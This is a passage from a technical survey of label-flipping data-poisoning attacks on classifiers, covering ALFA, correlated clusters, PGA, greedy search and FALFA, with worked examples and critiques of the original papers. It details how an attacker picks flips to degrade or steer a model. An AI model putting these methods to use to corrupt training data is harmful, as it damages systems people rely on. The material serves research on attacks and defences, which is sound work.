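In the correlated clusters attack, the attacker builds clusters of flips that do more damage together than separately. The attacker starts with M clusters, each a single randomly chosen flip, and tests about L random changes to each. Each change adds or removes one flip, and the attacker tests it by retraining the SVM and counting its errors on the original training labels. In each round, the attacker makes a new cluster from the best change found so far, tests about L changes to it, and discards the worst cluster. If a cluster exceeds the budget, the attacker reverses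 the flip whose removal reduces the damage least. After N rounds, where N is at least L, the attacker uses the best cluster found in any round.

The search takes roughly (M + N)(L + 1) retrainings, plus those for reversing flips. With a budget of 50, that is more than 2,500 retrainings, even with the fewest rounds allowed.

### Where ALFA lost

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues first used two-dimensional data again, with classes on either side of a line or a parabola. They trained on 200 examples, flipped 20 labels and tested on 800 examples. These are the test errors, in per cent:

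| Pattern and SVM | No flips | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA | Clusters | alfa-tilt | alfa-cr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, linear | 2.25 | 5.5 | 4.125 | 4.875 | 4.875 | 10 | 5.125 | 8 |
| Line, RBF | 2.25 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 2.375 | 10.375 | 11.875 | 16.375 | 14.5 |
| Parabola, linear | 25.5 | 25.75 | 25 | 26.75 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 25 | 26.875 |
| Parabola, RBF | 2.5 | 5.875 | 6 | 2.875 | 14.625 | 21.75 | 8.625 | 13.125 |

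On the line, ALFA did less damage than all three alternatives with either kernel, and with the linear SVM it did less than even random flipping. That gap was small, with 39 test errors for ALFA and 44 for random flipping, and the random attacker kept the best of ten draws, so this hardly shows that random flipping is better. But it does show that ALFA's optimisation gained nothing there. ALFA did better on the parabola, where it tied for first place when attacking the linear SVM and came second with the RBF kernel. The linear SVM could not fit the parabola even without an attack, so no attack could do much more damage.

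Furthest-first flipping hardly affected the RBF classifiers, adding one error on the line and three on the parabola. An RBF boundary can enclose a few distant flipped points in small islands and stay the same elsewhere. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues suggest that flips far from the boundary may generally have little effect on non-linear SVMs. The 2012 experiments don't fit this well, since furthest-first needed fewer flips than random flipping on all ten real data sets with the RBF kernel. However, those experiments gave the losses a fixed weight, while the later experiments on real data chose both this weight and the kernel's width by cross-validation, testing each setting on held-out parts of the data.

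Those later experiments used 500 training and 500 test examples from each of five LIBSVM data sets (dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice), with up to 20% of the labels flipped. At 20%, ALFA and its three rivals raised the error to close to 50%, while random, nearest-first and furthest-first flipping hardly reached 30%. Correlated clusters was the strongest overall and came close to 50% on dna and seismic with the RBF kernel. ALFA and alfa-tilt matched it on acoustic and ijcnn1 with much less computation. Furthest-first again did rather well against linear SVMs, having nearly tied with ALFA in 2012.

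The results also weaken one argument for RBF kernels. Earlier theoretical work recommended bounded kernels, whose values cannot exceed a fixed limit, because they limit how much one manipulated example can change the classifier. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues point out that this protects against extreme feature values, which a label-flipping attacker cannot create. A non-linear boundary may be easier to attack because it can bend. On the data separated by a straight line, the four optimised attacks raised the linear SVM's error to between 5% and 10%, and the RBF classifier's to between 10% and 16%.

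### Steering the classifier towards a target

All of these attacks were designed for SVMs and aimed only to reduce accuracy. In 2017, Zhao, An and colleagues, in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, let the attacker choose what the victim should learn instead. The attacker picks a target classifier of any kind and fits a weight vector w* to its answers. Writing w' for the weights that the victim learns from the flipped labels, the attacker wants to

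maximise over z: the cosine of the angle between w' and w*,

with z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ L and every zᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

This is still a bilevel problem, because training produces w'. A spammer who only wants certain messages to get through would fit w* to those messages, labeled the way the spammer wants them classified. Zhao and colleagues call this an integrity attack. In an availability attack, which aims to ruin the classifier in general, the attacker fits w* to the training data with every label reversed.

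Training a linear classifier on fully reversed labels reverses the sign of every weight. Moving towards w* therefore means turning away from the clean classifier, which is also what alfa-tilt is designed to do. But Zhao and colleagues count the constant b as one of the weights, so shifting the boundary also contributes to the objective.

The formulation covers SVMs, least-squares SVMs (which penalise the squared distance of y f(x) from 1) and logistic regression. The logistic regression loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), is the cross-entropy loss for labels −1 and +1. An optimised label-flipping attack on a cross-entropy classifier therefore existed six years before FALFA, though it used gradients rather than a linear programme.

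The attack is called projected gradient ascent (PGA) and works as follows.

1. Give every flip variable a random value between 0 and 1, flip the labels with the largest values, and train the classifier.
2. Move the flip variables a step in the direction that raises the cosine.
3. Push them back into the permitted region, so that each lies between 0 and 1 and they sum to at most L.
4. Flip the labels with the largest values, retrain, and return to step 2.

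Read literally, the printed rule for step 4 never stops the flipping, the same fault as in the loop of the 2012 ALFA paper.

Step 2 needs the effect of each label on the trained weights. Zhao and colleagues start from the formula for the trained weights of a linear classifier,

w' = α₁y'₁x₁ + … + αₙy'ₙxₙ,

and treat every αᵢ as a constant. A small change in label y'ᵢ then changes w' by αᵢxᵢ times that amount. This saves the linear system that alfa-cr solves at every step, but it ignores the way training redistributes the weights αᵢ.

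In an SVM, examples well on the correct side of the boundary have αᵢ = 0, so the shortcut gives their labels zero gradient. These are the examples that furthest-first and the first round of ALFA would flip. PGA can flip them only if its random start favours them or the boundary later moves up to them. This may be one reason Zhao and colleagues ran PGA 50 times for each attack and kept the best result. In logistic regression no αᵢ is exactly zero, so every label receives some gradient, although it is small for examples the classifier gets confidently right.

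For kernels such as RBF, the weight vector w' would have infinitely many entries. Zhao and colleagues therefore use random Fourier features, a finite list of sines and cosines whose dot products approximate the kernel's values.

In a demonstration with 100 two-dimensional points, flipping 20 labels brought five kinds of classifier very close to an arbitrarily chosen boundary. In availability attacks on SVMs, PGA did significantly more damage than ALFA or random flipping. On the W8a data set, it reduced accuracy from 90% to 30% by flipping 30% of the labels.

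The comparison is less clear-cut because the accuracies were measured on the same training examples from which the attacker chose the flips. PGA also had 50 random starts, whereas ALFA always starts from the same point and gains nothing from repetition.

Zhao and colleagues also report that PGA scales much better, because ALFA solves two growing optimisation problems in every round while PGA only trains a linear classifier with LIBLINEAR, a fast solver. Much of that difference comes from the software, since LIBLINEAR could also solve ALFA's quadratic programme, which is ordinary SVM training once the flip variables are whole numbers. If every flip counts equally against the budget, ALFA's linear programme only has to select the flips that lower the objective most.

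### Attacking a model the attacker cannot see

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm can compute the flips against a substitute. Zhao and colleagues believed they were the first to study whether poisoning attacks transfer in this way. They computed attacks on five models with a budget of 30% of the labels, and then trained eight models on each set of tainted labels. Averaged over the Australian, Spambase and Skin data sets, the victims had these accuracies, in per cent:

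| Substitute attacked | SVM | Logistic regression | Least-squares SVM | Polynomial SVM | RBF SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 47 | 54 | 49 | 61 | 54 | 69 | 70 | 43 |
| Logistic regression | 55 | 53 | 51 | 61 | 65 | 69 | 70 | 41 |
| Least-squares SVM | 51 | 52 | 42 | 59 | 59 | 67 | 69 | 38 |
| Polynomial SVM | 77 | 67 | 66 | 60 | 68 | 67 | 72 | 50 |
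| RBF SVM | 86 | 83 | 80 | 81 | 49 | 70 | 70 | 61 |

Flips chosen against one linear model worked about as well against other linear models, and they also did considerable damage to the polynomial and RBF classifiers. Flips chosen against the RBF classifier hurt mainly that classifier. On the Skin dataset, they cut its accuracy to 38% but left a linear SVM at 94%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that linear models make better substitutes. A plausible reason is that a linear boundary moves only when many flips push it the same way, and such one-sided errors also mislead most other models. Flips that cancel out in a linear model can still distort an RBF boundary locally.

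The nearest-neighbour results probably don't measure transfer. By default, the MATLAB software the researchers used copies the label of the single closest training example, so the classifier reproduces its own training labels. If the researchers measured accuracy on the training examples here as well, flipping 30% of the labels would reduce accuracy to about 70%, whichever labels the attacker chose. Fourteen of the 15 nearest-neighbour results lie between 69% and 71%. The decision trees, which can also fit their training labels closely, score near 70% too.

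"Black-box" here refers only to the model. The attacker still knows every training example and its label, and can change any of them.

### Trying every remaining flip

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposes a defence based on nearest neighbours and introduces a simple greedy attack to test it. The attacker holds a separate validation set of correctly labelled examples. At each step, they try flipping each unflipped label in turn, retrain the classifier every time, and measure its average loss on this set. They keep the flip that gives the highest loss.

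The first step takes n retrainings, the second n − 1, and so on. Altogether, L flips require

n + (n − 1) + … + (n − L + 1) = nL − L(L − 1)/2

retrainings. For 100 examples and 20 flips that makes 1,810.

Paudice and colleagues attacked a linear classifier with the hinge loss. They used a greedy search because trying every combination of labels is intractable, with about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 100. Chang and colleagues later described the attack as a version of ALFA for neural networks that traverses all combinations of the labels, which doesn't match the 2018 paper. They are right that it is slower than ALFA, which typically needs only 5 to 10 retrainings for the whole set of flips.

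The number of retrainings limits the attack to small training sets. Paudice and colleagues used 100 training examples from each of three data sets, although one of them, images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, contained 13,007. Flipping 20% of those 13,007 labels would have taken about 30 million retrainings. With 20 of the 100 labels flipped, the average test error rose by a factor of 2.8 on a breast cancer data set, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on Spambase.

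The experiments didn't include ALFA or random flipping for comparison, so these factors don't show how much the extra retraining improves the attack. It is also unclear which data guided the attacker. The attack requires a validation set, but the description of the experiments mentions only one, which the attacker can't access.

The greedy attacker measures the effect of each flip instead of predicting it, which avoids the main weakness of ALFA's surrogate. But the greedy attacker never undoes a flip, whereas ALFA chooses the whole set again in every round. A higher validation loss also doesn't always mean more errors. Take the logistic regression without features, trained on six positive and three negative examples, and a validation set with the same mix. Flipping a negative label raises the average cross-entropy loss from 0.637 to 0.669, while flipping a positive one raises it only to 0.662.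 The greedy attacker therefore flips two negative labels in a row, which brings the loss to 0.811. The classifier still predicts positive for every example, only with more confidence, so its error rate stays at 33%. Flipping two positive labels would have raised the error rate to 67%, at a loss of only 0.737.

In the table, N is the number of steps, trials or rounds that the attacker allows, M is the number of clusters, and T is the number of gradient steps in one run. Every attack also needs the complete training set with its labels.

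| Attack | What the attacker optimises | What else the attacker must know | Retrainings per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFA | Surrogate: loss of f' minus loss of f on the flipped labels | The SVM's kernel and settings | Usually 5/L to 10/L |
| alfa-cr | Loss of f' on the original training labels, plus the penalty | The SVM's kernel and settings | N/L, at least 1, with a linear system to solve at each step |
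| alfa-tilt | Angle between the clean and tainted planes | The SVM's kernel and settings | N/L |
| Correlated clusters | Errors of f' on the original training labels | The learning algorithm | About M + N, with N at least L |
| PGA | Cosine between the tainted weights and a target | The learning algorithm, or a good substitute | 50T/L with 50 random starts |
| Greedy search | Loss of f' on a validation set | The learning algorithm and a clean validation set | n − (L − 1)/2 on average |

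## 2023: the cross-entropy attack and its change of variables

FALFA, by Chang and colleagues, keeps the alternation between retraining and linear programming that Xiao, Xiao and Eckert introduced with ALFA. The two attacks differ in the loss, how the labels enter the budget, and the starting point.

### From the attacker's goal to ALFA's objective

Chang and colleagues start with an attacker who wants to minimise

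(loss of f' on the flipped training labels) − (loss of f' on the clean test data).

A low loss on the training labels conceals the attack, because the user sees a model that fits its data well. A high loss on the test data is the damage. The attacker has no test data, however, so Chang and colleagues replace this objective with

(loss of f' on the flipped training labels) − (loss of f on the flipped training labels),

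where the attacker may flip at most nε labels. They present FALFA as derived directly from the adversary's goal, but this is ALFA's surrogate objective without the penalty on large weights. Leaving out the penalty makes no difference to the linear programme, since the penalty doesn't depend on the labels.

They justify the replacement by arguing that training and test data come from the same distribution, so labels that the clean model fits badly will indirectly raise the test loss. This doesn't quite follow. A shared distribution lets the attacker use the training examples with their original labels in place of the test set, but it doesn't justify replacing the tainted model f' with the clean model f.

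The replacement is useful for a different reason. If the attacker kept f' in both places and measured the damage on the original training labels, then with f' fixed, flipping a label would lower the objective only if f' already fitted the flipped label better than the original one. The attacker would therefore never flip an example that the tainted model still classifies correctly, and would find few labels to flip when attacking a good classifier. With the clean model in the objective, a flip can lower the objective as soon as retraining has reduced the probability the model assigns to the original label.

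### Cross-entropy reduces each example to two scores

Chang and colleagues print the cross-entropy loss as

y[−log p + log(1 − p)].

The full loss, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), equals this expression minus log(1 − p), so their version lacks a term. The expression in brackets is the negative of the score s, the log-odds of the positive class. They call it α when it comes from the tainted model and β when it comes from the clean one. With both models fixed, the objective becomes

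(α − β)·y' = (s₁ − s'₁)y'₁ + … + (sₙ − s'ₙ)y'ₙ.

Each new label y'ᵢ has a coefficient equal to the clean score minus the tainted score. The attacker computes the clean scores once and the tainted scores after every retraining.

The missing term doesn't affect which labels the attacker chooses, because it would add log(1 − pᵢ) − log(1 − p'ᵢ) for each example whether its label is 0 or 1.

The missing term would matter if someone trained a model on the printed loss. Examples with label 0 would always have zero loss, and the loss of an example with label 1 would keep falling as its score rose, so the best model would classify every example as positive with unlimited confidence. The victim therefore has to train on the full loss. The missing term also changes after every retraining, so an attacker has to include it to check whether one round improved on the last.

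Computing α and β directly from the network's outputs, as a₀ − a₁, is safer than computing them from the probabilities. If s is 20, the probability p rounds to exactly 1 in the single-precision arithmetic that neural networks often use. The logarithm of 1 − p is then minus infinity, and if this happens with both models, the coefficient is undefined.

### Six examples and two flips

Suppose the attacker may flip two of six labels, and a first retraining has produced the tainted scores in this table.

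| Example | Original label | Clean score s | Tainted score s' | Coefficient s − s' | Change in objective from a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | −2.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 | +0.4 |

Flipping a label from 1 to 0 removes its coefficient from the objective, and flipping a label from 0 to 1 adds it. The two largest reductions come from examples 1 and 4, so the attacker flips those. The objective falls by 3.5, from 2.3 to −1.2. With the missing term restored, it also falls by 3.5, from 0.56 to −2.94.

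The last column shows how much confidence in the original label the model lost in retraining, where confidence is the size of the score. A flip lowers the objective by that amount. In example 1, the log-odds of the original label fell from 3.0 to 1.0. In example 6, they rose from 0.5 to 0.9, so a flip would work against the direction the model is already moving.

Furthest-first flipping would also choose examples 1 and 4, which have the largest clean scores. With a budget of three, furthest-first would add example 3, whereas FALFA would add example 2. FALFA would not flip example 3 at any budget in this round, because the tainted model now gives the example's original label a higher probability.

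### Taking the absolute value out of the budget

The budget in the paper is

|y'₁ − y₁| + … + |y'ₙ − yₙ| ≤ nε.

An absolute value isn't linear. Chang and colleagues remark that one could get rid of it by considering all permutations of the labels, which would be expensive. They use a multiplier instead:

λᵢ = 1 if yᵢ = 0, and λᵢ = −1 if yᵢ = 1.

The term λᵢ(y'ᵢ − yᵢ) equals |y'ᵢ − yᵢ| for both starting labels. If yᵢ is 0, the label can only rise, so the difference is already zero or positive. If yᵢ is 1, the label can only fall, so multiplying the difference by −1 makes it zero or positive. The equality still holds when the relaxation allows values between 0 and 1. For example, lowering a label from 1 to 0.7 uses 0.3 of the budget under either expression.

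The original labels are known, so every λᵢ is a constant and the budget is linear in the new labels. For the six examples, it reads

(1 − y'₁) + (1 − y'₂) + (1 − y'₃) + y'₄ + y'₅ + y'₆ ≤ 2.

The attacker now solves a linear programme that minimises (α − β)·y' subject to this budget, with every y'ᵢ between 0 and 1. Chang and colleagues rely on the simplex method to return zeros and ones, which it does when nε is a whole number.

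The multiplier is neat, but a search through permutations was never the only alternative. A standard way to handle absolute values in a linear programme is to add a variable tᵢ for each example and require

tᵢ ≥ y'ᵢ − yᵢ, tᵢ ≥ yᵢ − y'ᵢ, and t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ nε.

Each tᵢ must then be at least as large as the change in the corresponding label, so the budget limits the label changes as intended. This adds n variables and 2n constraints, which using the multiplier avoids.

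The quantity λᵢ(y'ᵢ − yᵢ) is the flip variable zᵢ. Replacing y'ᵢ with yᵢ + λᵢzᵢ turns FALFA's programme into the one-variable programme that Xiao, Biggio and colleagues had already published, with cross-entropy loss in place of hinge loss.

### A sign that would switch off the budget

The pseudocode sets λ to −1 for label 0 and 1 for label 1, the opposite of the signs in the text. Every term λᵢ(y'ᵢ − yᵢ) is then zero or negative, so the sum cannot exceed nε and the constraint holds for any labels.

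In the six-example case, the attacker would flip examples 1, 2, 4 and 5 with a budget of two. Repeating the loop could make things worse. If a logistic regression classifies every training example correctly and the attacker reverses all the labels, retraining reverses every score, so each example loses twice its original confidence. Every flip then looks worthwhile, and the next linear programme keeps all the labels reversed.

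The text gives the correct rule and the reason for it, so the sign in the pseudocode is most likely a misprint. Anyone who implements FALFA from the pseudocode can catch the mistake by counting the flips.

### The loop and its random start

The complete attack runs as follows.

1. Train the clean model on the original labels and compute β.
2. Flip some labels at random.
3. Train the tainted model on the current labels.
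4. Compute α from the tainted model's scores.
5. Solve the linear programme to choose new labels.
6. Return to step 3 and repeat.

The linear programme always counts changes from the original labels. A label that the attacker flipped at random in step 2 can therefore return to its original value in step 5 and free up part of the budget.

Without step 2, the attack could stall immediately because the solver might return the original labels. If the tainted model is the same as the clean one, α equals β and every coefficient is zero, so all choices within the budget are equally good, including no flips.

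Neural network training usually begins with random weights, so two networks trained on the same labels give somewhat different scores. The coefficients would therefore not be exactly zero, but would reflect random differences between the two training runs. Such differences also affect every later round. A network that fits its training data very confidently may give an example a score of 15 in one run and 25 in another, which could outweigh the effect of the flips.

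ALFA doesn't need random flips, because Xiao, Xiao and Eckert set all the tainted losses to zero in the first round. The equivalent in FALFA would be to set α to zero, as if the tainted model gave every example a probability of one half. Each coefficient would then be the clean score, and the attacker would flip the labels the clean model is most confident about.

A random start may lead to much the same place. Suppose the random flips affect 10% of the labels, and the retrained model matches the new label frequencies closely. An example that had probability p of being positive is now positive with probability

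0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

This changes the scores of three positive examples as follows.

| Clean probability | Clean score | Tainted probability | Tainted score | Loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.89 | 2.11 | 2.48 |

Random noise reduces confidence most where it was highest. The first linear programme would therefore pick the examples furthest from the boundary, as ALFA's first round does. On a small training set, several random flips may also happen to fall close together. The scores around them then drop further, and the attacker will tend to flip more labels there.

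Different random starts can thus lead to different sets of flips, so an attacker can run FALFA several times and keep the most harmful result, as Zhao and colleagues did with their gradient attack. In their two-dimensional demonstration, which included logistic regression, the flipped points formed two clusters, one from each class, and most were extreme points. The linear programme in FALFA should favour similar patterns, since each flip in a cluster reduces the model's confidence in the original labels of the other flipped points there.

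### How non-linear was the objective?

Once the models are fixed, the objective is linear in the labels, because each label only selects one of two fixed numbers. This is true for any loss, including cross-entropy and hinge loss, and for deep networks too. Chang and colleagues nonetheless describe their main contribution as a transformation that turns "highly non-linear objective functions" into linear programming problems.

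The same is true of the hinge loss. Suppose the scores in the six-example table came from two SVMs, with the label −1 in place of 0. Flipping each label in turn would change the surrogate objective by −2.0, −1.0, +0.2, −1.5, −0.4 and +0.8. These are also fixed coefficients in a linear programme, and the attacker would again flip examples 1 and 4.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert wrote their 2012 objective for an arbitrary loss function, and it was already linear in the variables that select the labels. They introduced the hinge loss only afterwards, to attack SVMs. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later did the same with one variable per example. Inserting the cross-entropy loss into their formula and subtracting is enough to obtain FALFA's coefficients.

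There is a genuine non-linearity in the attacker's problem, but it comes from retraining. Consider again the logistic regression without features, trained on six positive and three negative examples. Let z₁ and z₂ be the flip variables of two of the positive examples. If the attacker retrains the model for every choice of flips, the surrogate objective is approximately

−0.24z₁ − 0.24z₂ − 0.45z₁z₂.

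One flip lowers the objective by 0.24 and two flips lower it by 0.93, almost four times as much. Each flip makes the other more effective, an effect represented by the product z₁z₂, which a linear programme cannot contain. This term disappears only because the attacker holds the tainted model fixed while choosing the labels, a step ALFA introduced. The formula for α − β and the multiplier λ do not remove it.

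The same reasoning applies to other quantities that depend on a label while the model is fixed, such as the gradient of the loss. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, the attacker chooses flips at each training step instead of once before training.

### What is special about cross-entropy

Flipping a label changes the cross-entropy loss in proportion to the score, which is not true of the hinge loss. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, call losses with this property linear-odd. Their list includes the logistic loss and the squared loss, but not the standard hinge loss.

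They were interested in training good models from unreliable labels, but their result also helps to explain the attack. They show that, for a linear classifier, a linear-odd loss splits into a part that doesn't depend on the labels and a part that depends on them only through one vector, which is the average over all examples of the features multiplied by the label (−1 or +1). With labels 0 and 1, the feature total of the positive examples and the number of positive examples carry the same information. FALFA's missing term, −log(1 − p), doesn't depend on the labels.

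This means that flipping different labels can produce the same logistic regression classifier. Suppose each example has a single feature, and the attacker flips two positive examples whose features are 1 and 5. The sum of the positive examples' features falls by 6, and their number falls by 2. Flipping two positive examples with features 2 and 4 has the same effect on both numbers, so the victim trains the same classifier. With an SVM, the two attacks could produce different classifiers.

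For logistic regression, FALFA's objective can be written in terms of the same quantities. If w and b are the clean model's weights and constant, and w' and b' the tainted model's, then

(α − β)·y' = (w − w')·(feature total of the positives) + (b − b') × (number of positives).

To make this small, the attacker looks for flips that shift the feature total in the direction of w' − w, the change in the weights during retraining. Similarly, it looks for flips that shift the number of positives in the direction of b' − b. Each round pushes the classifier further in the direction that the previous flips moved it. Random flips mostly shrink the weights towards zero, so the first push is roughly opposite to the clean classifier's weights, with some random sideways movement.

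This description is exact only when the features stay fixed. A neural network's last layer is also a linear classifier, but its inputs come from hidden layers that change with every retraining. The coefficients are still sᵢ − s'ᵢ, but the attacker can no longer summarise the labels in one fixed total.

The linear relationship also has a drawback for the attacker, because a drop in score of a given size counts the same under cross-entropy wherever it occurs. Suppose retraining lowers the score of one positive example from 6 to 3 and that of another from 1 to −1. The model's probability for the first example falls only from 99.8% to 95.3%, while the second example crosses the boundary and is misclassified. An attacker using cross-entropy would value the two flips at 3 and 2 and choose the first. With the hinge loss, the values would be 3 and 4, because a change near the boundary counts double,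 so the attacker would choose the second. The second flip seems to be the better choice for raising the victim's error rate.

FALFA's contribution is therefore smaller than Chang and colleagues claim. They applied ALFA's alternating method to softmax networks and found that the coefficients reduce to a difference of scores. This makes the attack easy to use on any classifier that outputs log-odds. The multiplier lets the attacker write the budget directly in terms of the new labels. The surrogate objective, the relaxation and the linear programme were already available, and logistic regression had been a target since 2017. Chang and colleagues credit the transformation with greatly reducing computing time. It does so compared with a search through all permutations, but not compared with the linear programme of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, which is the same size.

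## What the linear programme solves exactly, and what remains hard

ALFA and FALFA both solve a linear programme in every round, which the attacker can do exactly by sorting a list of numbers. The difficulty comes from retraining, and part of it remains even when every linear programme is solved exactly.

### Sorting instead of a solver

Let cᵢ be the change in the surrogate objective when the attacker flips label i and both models stay fixed. For cross-entropy, cᵢ is the log-odds of the original label under the tainted model minus its log-odds under the clean one. Leaving out a constant, the attacker has to

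minimise c₁z₁ + … + cₙzₙ, with z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ L and every zᵢ between 0 and 1.

If L is a whole number, the solution is to flip the L labels with the most negative cᵢ, or all the negative ones if there are fewer than L. Any other choice can be turned into this one by exchanges that never raise the objective. Moving budget to a label that has a lower coefficient and is not fully flipped lowers the objective, as does restoring a flipped label with a positive coefficient or using spare budget on a negative one. For the six examples and two flips above, the solution is to flip examples 1 and 4.

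At a 10% poisoning rate, the label budget nε is fractional for five of the ten data sets that Chang and colleagues used. The breast cancer data have 455 training examples, so the budget is 45.5 labels. If enough coefficients are negative, the linear programme flips 45 labels and sets a 46th to 0.5. The simplex method therefore doesn't always return the zeros and ones that Chang and colleagues rely on. Cross-entropy training works with a label of 0.5, so an attacker might not notice the error. Rounding nε down before solving the programme avoids the fractional label.

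Unequal costs make the problem harder. If flipping label i costs vᵢ, the relaxed problem is a fractional knapsack. The attacker ranks the labels by gain per unit of cost, −cᵢ/vᵢ, and flips them in that order until the budget runs out. Only the last label can be fractional, but dropping it may leave most of the budget unused. Suppose the budget is 10, label A costs 1 and gains 2, and label B costs 10 and gains 10. The relaxed solution flips A and nine-tenths of B. The greedy rounding that Xiao, Xiao and Eckert describe would flip only A, for a gain of 2, although flipping only B would gain 10.

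The attacker can guard against this by choosing the better of two options: making all the whole flips, or flipping only the fractional label. If no single flip exceeds the budget, this achieves at least half of the best possible gain, because the two options together gain at least as much as the relaxed solution. Finding the exact best set is the 0/1 knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general but manageable when the costs are small whole numbers.

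### Which examples the sort selects

For a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, the coefficients have a simple geometric meaning. The change in the score of an example between the clean and the tainted model is

(w' − w)·xᵢ + (b' − b).

With labels −1 and +1, cᵢ is this change multiplied by yᵢ. The attacker therefore flips the negative examples that lie furthest along w' − w and the positive examples that lie furthest in the opposite direction.

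Suppose a clean model has weights (1, 0), a tainted model has weights (0.6, −0.8), and neither has a constant term. The difference w' − w is (−0.4, −0.8). All four examples below are equally far from the clean boundary.

| Features | Label | Clean score | Tainted score | cᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | +1 | 3 | 0.2 | −2.8 |
| (3, −2) | +1 | 3 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| (−3, −2) | −1 | −3 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
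| (−3, 2) | −1 | −3 | −3.4 | +0.4 |

Furthest-first flipping has no reason to prefer any of them. The linear programme picks the first and third.

### Why half-flipped labels cannot help

The sorting argument covers one round, with both models fixed. The same conclusion holds for the whole surrogate objective, in which the victim retrains for every choice of labels, but proving this requires a separate argument because the objective is no longer linear.

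Write G(z) for the surrogate after ideal retraining: the lowest training loss any model can reach on labels z, including any penalty, minus the clean model's loss on them. Consider a point halfway between two choices of flips, z and z*. Whichever model is best at the halfway point, its training loss there is the average of its losses on z and z*. Neither can be lower than what the best model for that choice achieves. The clean model's loss at the halfway point is also an average, so

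G(halfway point) ≥ ½G(z) + ½G(z*).

The same holds for any other weighted average, so G is concave. This is because the best training loss is a minimum of functions that are each linear in the labels plus a constant, and such a minimum is always concave. Every point of the feasible region is a weighted average of its corners, so G reaches its minimum at a corner.

With equal costs and a whole-number budget L, every corner of the feasible region consists of zeros and ones. If two labels were fractional, the attacker could shift a little budget between them in either direction, so the point would lie midway between two other feasible points and would not be a corner. If only one were fractional, the total would be below L and that label could move up or down by itself, so the point again would not be a corner.

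The relaxation is therefore exact for the entire surrogate problem when every flip uses the same amount of the budget. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert introduced it to avoid an integer programme. The argument doesn't require a convex loss or a linear model, so it also covers neural networks, provided training finds the lowest loss. It does not cover the fractional labels in alfa-cr, because the hinge loss is not linear in the label itself.

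For the logistic regression without features, trained on six positive and three negative examples, flipping one positive label changes the surrogate by −0.24. Flipping half of that label changes it by −0.06, a quarter as much.

### Where the alternation gets stuck

The problem remains hard even with an exact relaxation, because a concave function can have local minima at many corners. The attacker would have to compare them all to be sure of finding the lowest.

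Alternating between retraining and sorting moves the labels from corner to corner. When training has a single best solution, the coefficients cᵢ are the slopes of G at the current labels, up to a constant factor if the attacker scales the loss. The linear programme minimises the linear function tangent to G at those labels. Since G is concave, it lies on or below this tangent everywhere, so the real improvement is at least as large as predicted. In the nine-example model with one positive label flipped and a budget of two, the linear programme predicts that a second positive flip will bring the surrogate to −0.71, and retraining brings it to −0.93.

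As with ALFA, exact retraining and a fixed budget ensure that no complete round raises the objective, and that the loop ends if the attacker stops when a round brings no improvement. But it may end in a poor place. With a budget of two, the same model has these possible outcomes:

| Labels flipped | Surrogate | Tainted score | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two positive | −0.93 | −0.22 | 67% |
| One of each | 0 | 0.69 | 33% |
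| Two negative | −1.20 | 2.08 | 33% |

If the attacker starts with two positive flips, every remaining positive label also has a negative coefficient and every negative label has a positive coefficient, so the linear programme keeps two positive flips and the loop stops. Flipping two negative labels would give a lower surrogate, but the attacker would have to replace both flips at once, because replacing only one raises the surrogate to zero. With a budget of one, the loop can stop at a positive flip with a surrogate of −0.24, even though replacing it with a negative flip would lower the surrogate to −0.27.

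The outcome depends on the starting point. Setting all tainted scores to zero leads to flipping two positive labels. A random start, as in FALFA, picks one of 36 possible pairs of labels to flip. Both labels are positive in 15 of these pairs and negative in three. The other 18 pairs have one of each, so the flips cancel and the tainted model equals the clean one. All coefficients in the linear programme's objective are then zero, and it gives no basis for choosing which labels to flip.

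### What stochastic gradient descent takes away

These guarantees assume that retraining finds the model with the lowest training loss. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert could rely on this because SVM training is a convex problem. Chang and colleagues, however, train a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons by stochastic gradient descent, for at most 400 passes through the data.

Such training may stop at a higher loss than the previous network would have had on the new labels, so a round can raise the objective. Training twice on the same labels can also produce different coefficients. The attacker might then return to an earlier set of labels and choose a different set next, so the argument that the loop must end no longer holds. Chang and colleagues repeat the loop until the labels converge, but they don't prove that the labels will converge.

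An attacker could recover part of the guarantee by keeping the old network whenever the new one has a higher loss on the current labels, so that the surrogate objective never rises. The surrogate also has a lower limit, because the tainted loss cannot be negative and the clean model's loss on any permitted labels is finite. Stopping once the improvement falls below a fixed amount would therefore ensure that the loop ends, though not that it finds a good set of flips.

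### A lower surrogate is not always more damage

The table above shows a more serious problem than a poor local minimum. Two negative flips give the lowest surrogate value but leave the error rate at 33%, while two positive flips double the error rate despite a higher surrogate value. An attacker who ran the method repeatedly and kept the run with the lowest surrogate value would therefore choose the harmless attack.

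For cross-entropy, an identity shows how the surrogate relates to damage. Flipping a label raises a model's loss on that example by the log-odds the model gives the original label. Writing this down for the clean and the tainted model and subtracting gives

log-odds lost on the flipped examples = victim's gain + damage.

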